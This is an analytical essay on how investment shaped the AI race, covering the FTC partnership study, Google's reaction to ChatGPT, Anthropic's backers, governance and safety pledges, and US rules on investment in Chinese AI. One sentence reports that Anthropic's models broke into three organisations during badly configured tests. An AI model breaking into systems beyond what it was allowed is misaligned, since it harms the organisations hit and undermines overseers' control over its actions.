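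Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from that section. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that the staff had looked at only three partnerships, had finished within a year, and had themselves written that the effect on competition was beyond their scope. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns, though she thought the study left no doubt that the three providers were shaping how AI develops.

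The two commissioners were right that the evidence can't establish harm. A provider might have turned start-ups away in 2023 because chips were scarce everywhere, and the staff had no similar provider without a partnership for comparison. But the disputed section also contains facts from the companies' own files, which aren't speculation. Ferguson still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies didn't control AI developers in order to weaken competition from those developers.

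Regulators in Britain, France and the European Union also examined such partnerships. Microsoft had taken a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return, and it gave the seat up in July 2024 while regulators were looking into the relationship. This was the clearest change at OpenAI, but a small one, and Microsoft continued to receive information from the company in other ways.

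### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Altman called it a "research preview" of existing technology. Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, a language model made for conversation. It had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but had let only limited numbers of people try it.

ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google because people might ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise type into Google's search engine, where the company sells advertising. In December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto new AI products. In January the newspaper reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to advise on the response. Google was planning more than 20 AI products for the year and, according to an internal presentation, could "recalibrate"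 how much risk it would accept in releasing them.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. An advertisement for Bard showed it making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

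In April Google merged its Google Brain and DeepMind laboratories into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. After years of seeking more independence from Google, he now ran its most important commercial project. The two laboratories had been developing separate models. The merger left one fewer competing team but a stronger one, because the laboratories could combine their researchers and chips to build a single model, Gemini, which was released in December.

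Google's response continued for years. In August 2024 it made a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder and one of Google's best-known former researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the FTC cited. Shazeer had publicly said that Google had become too cautious about AI. On his return, he became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

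Google's greater willingness to take risks fits the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which teams cut corners in a close race. But this doesn't show that Bard was dangerous. Its false claim embarrassed Google and hurt its shareholders, but nobody else. Some of Google's earlier caution may also have been meant to protect its search business rather than the public.

### The money or the product?

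The order of events suggests that Google reacted to ChatGPT rather than to news of Microsoft's investments. When Microsoft announced its first $1 billion in July 2019, Google made no comparable change to its laboratories. The "code red" came in December 2022, about a month before Microsoft announced the $10 billion investment. The companies also kept the 2021 investment secret until January 2023, so its announcement can't have prompted the "code red".

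But Microsoft's money helped make ChatGPT possible. OpenAI trained the models behind it on Azure, with computing power that the first two investments had secured. Without Microsoft, the $500 million round would have covered almost ten years of spending at the 2018 rate, but OpenAI planned to spend faster than that. OpenAI would probably have trained its models later, or trained smaller ones. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than no ChatGPT at all, especially if another cloud provider had eventually invested.

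Without Microsoft's early investments, Google's response might have been delayed by less time than ChatGPT. Other developers were working on chatbots, and one of them might have released a popular one first. If that had happened six months after ChatGPT's actual launch date, the investments sped up Google's response by at most six months, even if they sped up ChatGPT by two years.

Microsoft's $10 billion investment came too late to cause Google's initial alarm, but it probably helped keep the pressure on. It paid for more computing power when OpenAI was turning users away, and for training larger models. Microsoft also put OpenAI's technology into Bing, which a venture capital firm investing the same amount couldn't have done. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Bing remained far smaller than Google Search, so its success with users can't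 explain much of Google's effort. The threat from Bing may explain some of the haste, since Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's Bing event and opened it to the public six weeks later.

Google responded almost three and a half years after Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment in OpenAI, once OpenAI had a product that Google's own customers were using. In 2021, two years after the investment, an investor would have seen little sign that it had made Google speed up. This delay makes the rival response *r* easy to underestimate.

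## Anthropic's backers, from safety-minded investors to Amazon and Google

Microsoft's support for OpenAI also helped create another competitor. In 2020 a team led by Dario Amodei trained GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than any before it, on hardware Microsoft supplied. Amodei fell out with Altman, partly over how OpenAI released the model, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. They said they would put safety first, and their first large investors were people who worried about AI risk.

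### Who paid for Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, who had owned about 1% of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. It raised $124 million, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes, led a second round of $580 million.

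By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so these two rounds supplied about 0.5% of the total. They probably had much more effect per dollar than the rest. Most venture capital firms had reportedly turned Anthropic down, and investors had not yet seen ChatGPT attract enormous numbers of customers. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic might have raised part of the $580 million elsewhere, but perhaps not until 2023.

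Anthropic had already received the cash when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him only non-voting shares. The people winding up FTX sold its stake of roughly 8% in 2024 to institutional buyers, including an Emirati state fund. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the proceeds at $884 million, but this covers only the larger of two sales. Anthropic received nothing from either sale because the buyers were purchasing existing shares from FTX.

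| Date | Lead or sole investor | Amount | What came with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $124 million | Endorsement by a known funder of work on AI risk |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million | No votes for him, by Amodei's account |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm | $450 million | A board seat for one of its partners |
| 2023 | Google | $2 billion | Cloud computing, no votes |
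| 2023 and 2024 | Amazon | $8 billion | Cloud computing and Amazon's own chips, no votes |
| February 2026 | GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and Coatue | $30 billion | Cash from investors with no cloud to sell |
| 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow | Milestones for the later payments |
| November 2026 | Google | $10 billion | More non-voting shares |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), and the list leaves out some of Google's other payments. The Amazon payments it includes add up to $13 billion, less than the $18 billion that Hindustan Times found in the prospectus. Amazon may already have paid some of the $20 billion it promised.

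Both companies mostly bought notes that they could later exchange for shares. Infobae reported exchange prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the offering price of $83, the notes with the $2.09 exchange price were worth about 40 times their cost.

Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, so the true percentages are slightly lower. Amazon would own 23.8% if it exchanged all its notes, but it chose to keep a cap on its ownership. Tallinn's current stake is unknown. Anthropic did not have to name investors who owned less than 5% and weren't selling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

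### Money without votes

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't elect any directors. The seven founders own about 10%, according to The Korea Times, but their jointly owned company gives them a majority of the general votes. Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use that majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders could therefore presumably outvote all other shareholders.

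The founders' share of the votes does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Founders usually give up some control when they take investment, which gives them a reason to raise less, but Anthropic's founders no longer have that reason. The voting limits protect them from investors who want the company to hurry, but also make it easier for them to take money and grow.

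The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023 to elect a majority of the board, is a check on the founders as well as the investors. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was one of the first trustees. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety. The board's own safety committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

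NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do it. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, but the staff brought him back within five days. Anthropic's employees have a more formal role, through a class of shares that carries votes on a few matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Many of them have most of their wealth in Anthropic and so have a great deal to gain from its growth, while only the trustees gain nothing from it.

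Investors can also influence Anthropic without voting. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus tie future payments to milestones. Google can make up to $30 billion conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and part of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets. If it slowed down for safety reasons and missed them, it might receive less money just as its revenue was falling. But by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could afford to lose a payment. A company with smaller reserves would be under much more pressure to meet the targets.

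### The argument for funding a careful developer

Amodei has called his strategy a "race to the top". Like the safety-minded investors who back him, he expects powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it. A careful company near the frontier can study the most capable systems, hire safety researchers and show that precautions are compatible with good business. Its competitors may then copy those precautions because customers and officials come to expect them, or because employees ask why their own company does less.

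Investors who accept this argument can also claim to have diverted resources from Anthropic's competitors. Researchers and chips that go to Anthropic are not available to other developers, and investors who buy Anthropic's shares have less money to spend on shares in its competitors.

The best evidence that Anthropic will risk business for its principles comes from a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to loosen Anthropic's rules against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Dubach, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action in March 2026 as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. Anthropic risked losing a contract, and the label could also frighten off other customers. But its refusal only keeps AI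 out of such weapons if other capable developers refuse too.

After dismissing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Amodei to become its chief executive or merge the two companies, and he declined. Dubach also treats this as evidence that Amodei was sincere about safety, because he gave up a lot by refusing. The refusal could equally count against him, since a merger would have left one fewer competitor and put a safety-minded leader in charge of OpenAI. Amodei may simply have doubted that he could control OpenAI, and Altman's return within days suggests he would have been right.

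Anthropic could also make its backers and staff rich enough to pay for much more safety work. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their stakes are worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so they would give away about $120 billion, though nobody has promised that all of it will go to AI safety. The drawback is that many of the people who fund and judge safety research would then have made their money from a frontier developer.

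### Another strong competitor

Tallinn himself had doubts, telling Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another developer was also proliferation. In March of that year, he signed an open letter calling on developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months.

Critics of Anthropic point out that Amodei had already tried a similar strategy at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them to allow time to make them safe. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and began selling access to it within months. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook asked their managers for the resources to build large models too. The strategy sped up AI development but gained little extra time for safety. Amodei's defenders can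 reply that he lacked the authority to delay the release, and that he founded Anthropic to have that authority.

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would do so. The following month TechCrunch reported that, in a pitch prepared for new investors, Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

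A competitor will see from the pitch that Anthropic expects the race to be over in two or three years and intends to win it. A competitor that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, even though people raising money tend to exaggerate and a company can expect a decisive lead without meaning to misuse it. The pitch also shows how Anthropic's argument changed with its audience. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had reasons besides profit to back a careful developer, whereas investors who wanted only a return needed to hear that Anthropic would beat its rivals.

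Anthropic's later products were often slightly ahead of the competition in some respect. In 2023 Claude could read about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a system that could operate a computer by itself.

### Did Anthropic hasten ChatGPT?

The most serious charge against Anthropic's early backers is that they helped to start the rush that followed ChatGPT. The story comes from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a November 2023 article in The Atlantic by Hao and Charlie Warzel. It reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch their own within weeks, using a model the company already had.

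Hao and Warzel attributed the order to three people who had been at the company. They named no source for the rumours and quoted no executive saying that Anthropic was the reason. All three people could be right about the order but still be guessing about the motive. Hao told the story again in her book, but that is not independent confirmation.

Kevin Roose of the New York Times lent this some support in February 2023, when he reported that some OpenAI executives had worried about competitors releasing chatbots before GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, was ready. His sources were also anonymous, and he did not say which competitors they meant. It is therefore fairly likely that fear of a rival hastened ChatGPT's release, but less certain that the rival was Anthropic. Google also had a chatbot, and far more money. OpenAI's leaders also launched ChatGPT to learn how people used a chatbot before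 they released GPT-4.

Anthropic did have a model that could worry rivals, having trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It later said it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. If the rumours prompted OpenAI to act, holding Claude back did not prevent a response, because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do. The $704 million from Tallinn's and Bankman-Fried's rounds had made Anthropic a credible threat before it had a product on sale.

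The size of the effect depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released a chatbot. If it would have waited for GPT-4, which came out on March 14, 2023, the rumours brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. ChatGPT ran on an existing model, so the launch did not make any system more capable, but it started Google's "code red" and the surge of investment sooner. On these assumptions, Anthropic could be blamed for a speed-up of at most three and a half months, unless competition from Anthropic had also hurried GPT-4.

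The same worry returned in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which did better than GPT-4 on several tests. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered what OpenAI would sacrifice to bring its next release forward by three months. OpenAI could hardly cut training, the writer reasoned, because it needed a better model than Claude 3, so it would have to cut time from safety testing or product design. The writer thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release early because it was only slightly ahead, but that a much larger lead would have put OpenAI under more pressure.

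### Safety policies and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to test its models as they grew and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind did so five months after that. All three companies named dangerous capabilities, tested for them and tied stronger precautions to the results.

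The order of the announcements fits the claim that rivals copied Anthropic, but Dubach argues that similar regulatory pressure might have led the companies to similar policies anyway. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. In late October, a few days before the summit and five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced that it was working on its policy. Either the summit or Anthropic's announcement could explain that timing.

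Governments are the better explanation for why later companies adopted such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of that deadline. California has since made such policies compulsory for the largest developers. Anthropic may still have mattered by giving officials a working example, since a government can more easily demand something that one company is already doing.

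However, the evaluation group METR helped develop the idea, and Christiano spent time refining it. A donor could have paid for that work without funding a frontier developer. But METR could not adopt the policy itself and show that a company could operate under it. On this account, Anthropic's contribution was to go first, which probably brought its rivals' policies forward by months, though they might have adopted such policies anyway.

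In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Dubach, citing Time, described the replacement as a non-binding framework that Anthropic said "can and will change".

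Under the new rule, Anthropic acts much like the leader in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, who takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic can argue that a developer that stops while level with its rivals loses its influence and barely delays the technology. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Investors who had funded the company partly because of the pledge found that its leaders could withdraw it, and the Trust did not stop them.

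Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had loosened its own policy, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic may later have copied something like OpenAI's escape clause. Or both companies may have responded separately to stronger competition. Rivals adopted the least demanding parts of Anthropic's policy, the thresholds and the testing. The pledge to stop would have been much harder to keep, and Anthropic itself did not keep it.

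### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in regardless of what others did. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

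This is stronger evidence of copying than the safety policies are, because Altman answered a specific proposal within days and adopted a specific part of it. Anthropic's position at the frontier probably also mattered. Outside groups had asked for this kind of access before, and Altman would have had less reason to match a promise by a laboratory that wasn't competing with him.

But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It had already let outside investigators into its offices after the Hugging Face breach, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Both companies therefore needed to reassure the public, and might have reached a similar arrangement even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

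A promise to host evaluators is also much easier to keep than a promise to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. As Hindustan Times reported it, Amodei's promise on the day of the listing to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" did not include that condition. The prospectus is probably the better guide, since a company can be sued for misleading investors in it. Anthropic also told investors that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against its public purpose, so it could slow down without necessarily breaking a duty to them.

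Evaluators could still make a later slowdown more likely by quickly exposing any company that broke a truce, which is why Fudenberg and Koh proposed them. For this to work, the evaluators must be free to report what they find, and every serious competitor must have them. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators, the two companies could not be sure that Google or Meta was holding back.

### Where Amazon's money might have gone

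Amazon's first $4 billion investment, in September 2023, is the easiest case for examining the claim that Anthropic takes money away from less careful developers. Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion disagreed about what Amazon would have done if Anthropic had refused. One thought Amazon could have backed another company, which could have become competitive by hiring from the leading laboratories. Another replied that the obvious alternatives, xAI and Inflection, had arguably only got started because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race.

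The first participant replied that ChatGPT would probably have been enough to get xAI and Inflection started, and added that the two of them were discussing two counterfactuals, a world in which Anthropic turned Amazon down and a world without Anthropic. The other participant still doubted that xAI and Inflection would have raised so much so quickly without Anthropic.

The first participant was right to separate Amazon's investment from Anthropic's wider effect on the race. Anthropic, xAI and Inflection all existed by September 2023, when Amazon announced the investment, and refusing the money would not have undone whatever Anthropic had contributed to the race by then. The evidence that Anthropic influenced either xAI or Inflection is also thin. Mustafa Suleyman and his partners founded Inflection in early 2022, before ChatGPT and when few people had heard of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who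 founded xAI, had quarrelled with OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

Amazon had few good alternatives to Anthropic in 2023. OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's cloud, and Google owned DeepMind. Inflection had just taken $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and xAI was a few months old. Amazon could have spent more on its own models, which were well behind. It developed them anyway, and in 2024 it hired the founders of Adept, another AI start-up. Because Amazon had money to spend and no leading model, it would probably have spent much of the $4 billion on AI even without Anthropic, but on a weaker team.

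If the weaker team would have made 40% as much progress with each dollar, the $4 billion would have produced as much progress there as $1.6 billion would at Anthropic. By taking the money, Anthropic therefore added as much progress to the field as $2.4 billion would buy at Anthropic.

This creates a difficulty for the argument about diverting money. If Amazon's second choice was weak, Anthropic kept the money from a developer that was unlikely to reach the frontier soon, and sped up the field considerably. The diversion was worth more if the second choice was nearly as good as Anthropic, but then the speed-up was small. An investor has to make the same assumption about the rival's strength when estimating both the benefit and the harm.

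Anthropic might have raised the money even without Amazon. Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion the month after Amazon's deal, and might have offered more if Amazon had not invested. Anthropic would then have depended on a single cloud provider, Google, which was also a leading competitor. Amazon's investment may therefore have affected Anthropic's independence more than its budget.

Anthropic diverted Amazon's money from OpenAI only for a while. In early 2026 Amazon joined OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, once OpenAI was free to buy computing from Amazon. By then Amazon, made richer by its gains on Anthropic, could afford to back both companies.

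## American money in Chinese AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same investors, so money that one doesn't raise often goes to the other. The US government is trying to keep American money from other competitors, Chinese AI developers. Since January 2, 2025, a Treasury Department rule has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and required investors to report others.

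The effect of a ban, like the effect of an investment, depends on displacement. If Chinese investors replace all the money that Americans withhold, the developer progresses just as fast. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury was also worried about the non-financial channels described in earlier cases, and it based a policy on them. Its rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), describes American investments as "often more valuable than their capital alone" because they bring "intangible benefits" such as contacts and management help.

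### What the rule bans

The rule covers purchases of shares, some loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors have to find out what the Chinese company does and decide for themselves whether the rule applies, because Treasury does not review deals one at a time.

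Holland & Knight's legal guide *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) sorts deals into banned, reportable and unaffected. For AI, the category depends on what the company's systems are for and how much computing went into training them. The ban covers companies that develop AI exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that intend their AI for such use. A deal is reportable if the AI was designed for one of these uses among others. It is also reportable if the company intends its AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024).

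The computing thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*, the ban applies above 10²⁵ operations and the reporting requirement above 10²³. The threshold for a ban falls to 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. An investor has 30 days after completing a reportable deal to notify Treasury.

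The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. If computing were the only test, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek at the time but would have had to report it.

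The rule makes an exception for publicly traded shares. Steptoe's *Treasury Finalizes Outbound Investment Regime* also lists exceptions for shares that employees receive as pay, for stakes of up to $2 million in a pooled fund, and for larger stakes if the investor has a binding promise that the fund won't use the money for a covered deal. Treasury's 2024 draft denied exceptions to investors who received more than the standard protections for minority shareholders. The exceptions are meant for passive investors, who are unlikely to supply much besides money.

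Enforcement has been modest so far. In July 2026 Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Congress has authorised up to $150 million to run the programme. But Treasury had asked for seven new staff and less than $10 million, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

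### From executive order to statute

The rule began with an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023 under emergency powers, and a later president could have cancelled it. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), whose provisions last seven years. The act extended the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and to investment in Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. American sanctions already blocked most investment in those countries, so China is still the main target.

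Treasury has until March 13, 2027, to write new regulations under the act, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The 2025 rule stays in force until the new regulations take effect, according to Treasury guidance quoted in HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a much broader ban.

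| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Developers of AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or above 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ for biological data) | Developers of any AI system |
| Reportable | Developers of AI for certain other uses, or above 10²³ operations | None |
| Unaffected | All other AI developers | None |
| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Exempt |

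The draft calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but it would apply to ordinary AI products as well. According to Holland & Knight, Treasury explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". V3 supports this argument because it competed with systems that took far more computing to train. But the act did not require a total ban. The National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that Congress let Treasury set technical limits for both banned and reportable AI. The proposal would exempt deals of up to $50,000, but only reportable ones, so the exemption would not cover AI investments. The public has until December 7, 2026, to comment.

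The broader ban would settle disputes like the one over Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, and Semafor reported that the Treasury Department had asked Benchmark about the deal. Under the current rule, an investor can argue that such a company has only built a product on other companies' models. The proposal would treat any company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model as a developer.

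### Five benefits besides money

The intangible benefits Treasury lists are better standing, help with management, access to investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. Each could plausibly speed up a developer's work, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A famous investor may improve a start-up's standing and so help it hire researchers or win customers. Critics feared that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would have the same kind of endorsement effect. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004), David Hsu studied start-ups that had received several competing offers. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture capital firm with a strong reputation, and they accepted a price 10% to 14% lower for their shares. They evidently expected something besides cash, but Hsu's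 result doesn't show whether they valued the firm's name or its advice, or whether they got what they expected.

There is better evidence that management help works. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studied what happened when a new airline route made it quicker for investors to visit companies they had already funded. Those companies then innovated more, judging by their patents, and were more likely to go public or be acquired. The investors had chosen the companies before the route opened, so their skill at choosing can't fully explain the improvement. But these were American start-ups with American investors. A Chinese founder can also get advice from experienced Chinese venture capital firms, so losing an American adviser may do much less harm to a company in Beijing.

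An American investor could help a Chinese developer recruit researchers who work in California. DeepSeek seems to have needed little such help. More than half of the DeepSeek staff traced in a 2025 report from Stanford's Hoover Institution had never left China to study or work.

Market access probably matters less for AI models than for most products. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and has gained customers in the United States and elsewhere, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. It gained them while refusing outside investment. An American backer might be more useful to a company selling robots or cars, which need distributors, repairs and permits.

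The last item, further finance, is the easiest to look for in records of past deals, because a well-connected investor should attract others.

### How much American money there was

In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. These were about 17% of all such deals recorded in Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. They raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money raised in all the recorded deals.

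CSET counted the full value of every deal that an American investor joined toward the 37%, because the database rarely shows how much each investor paid. If an American firm put $5 million into a $100 million round, all $100 million went into the total. The American share of the money was therefore smaller than 37%, and possibly much smaller.

Dividing CSET's totals by the number of deals gives an average of about $100 million for deals with American investors and roughly $35 million for the others. This gap is consistent with Treasury's claim that American investors help a company raise more from other investors. But it could also arise if Americans preferred companies that were already popular, or joined later and larger rounds, and CSET's totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

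The count is also out of date. It ended a year before ChatGPT was released, when DeepSeek did not exist and MiniMax had only just begun. Much of the investment in Chinese AI at the time went to companies working on face recognition and driverless cars. The American firms have also changed. GGV Capital, which had taken part in more of the deals than any other American investor, announced in 2023 that it would split its American and Asian businesses. Sequoia Capital announced the same year that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HongShan. Both made these announcements before the rule took effect, probably in part because they expected it.

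American investment has continued. Treasury analysed about 300 investments by nearly 230 American investors over three years and estimated that its new proposal might cover about 200 deals a year, after allowing for unreported ones. The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms* (2026) took these figures from a news agency, which took them from The Epoch Times. They cover chips, biotechnology and other fields as well as AI, so they can't be compared with CSET's count.

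The official reports from investors have the same limitation. Treasury received roughly 100 in about 21 months under the current rule, according to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This is about 57 a year, which matches the yearly average of the AI deals CSET counted, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the reports also cover chips and leave out every AI deal below the thresholds.

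### DeepSeek without foreign money

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, is the clearest test of whether foreign money was needed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and long refused outside capital. With that money DeepSeek built V3 and then R1, a model that reasons step by step. R1 came close to the best American systems when it appeared in January 2025, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros* (2026).

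So a Chinese developer could get near the frontier without American investors, their contacts or their advice. DeepSeek still depended on the United States for hardware, since it trained V3 on Nvidia chips. It was also unusual because its owner had a profitable fund and a large stock of those chips. A start-up without such an owner might have needed venture capital, and in 2023 some of the most experienced venture capitalists in China still worked for American firms.

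High-Flyer's money was soon not enough for DeepSeek. By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had regained their lead, and DeepSeek turned to outside investors to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). Its first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang provided about 20 billion yuan, or 40%, and the largest outside investors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

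In April, people were talking about a DeepSeek funding round of at least $300 million, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Two months later, DeepSeek raised almost 25 times that amount. It soon began a second round with a target of 50 billion yuan, and investor demand exceeded the target after DeepSeek released a new model, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). The final amount was about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), The Business Times reported.

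If an American investor had joined that second round, almost all of its money would have displaced Chinese money, because DeepSeek had more willing investors than it had planned for. Displacement was probably much lower for the start-ups that American venture capital firms backed before 2022, when fewer Chinese investors were willing to spend on this scale.

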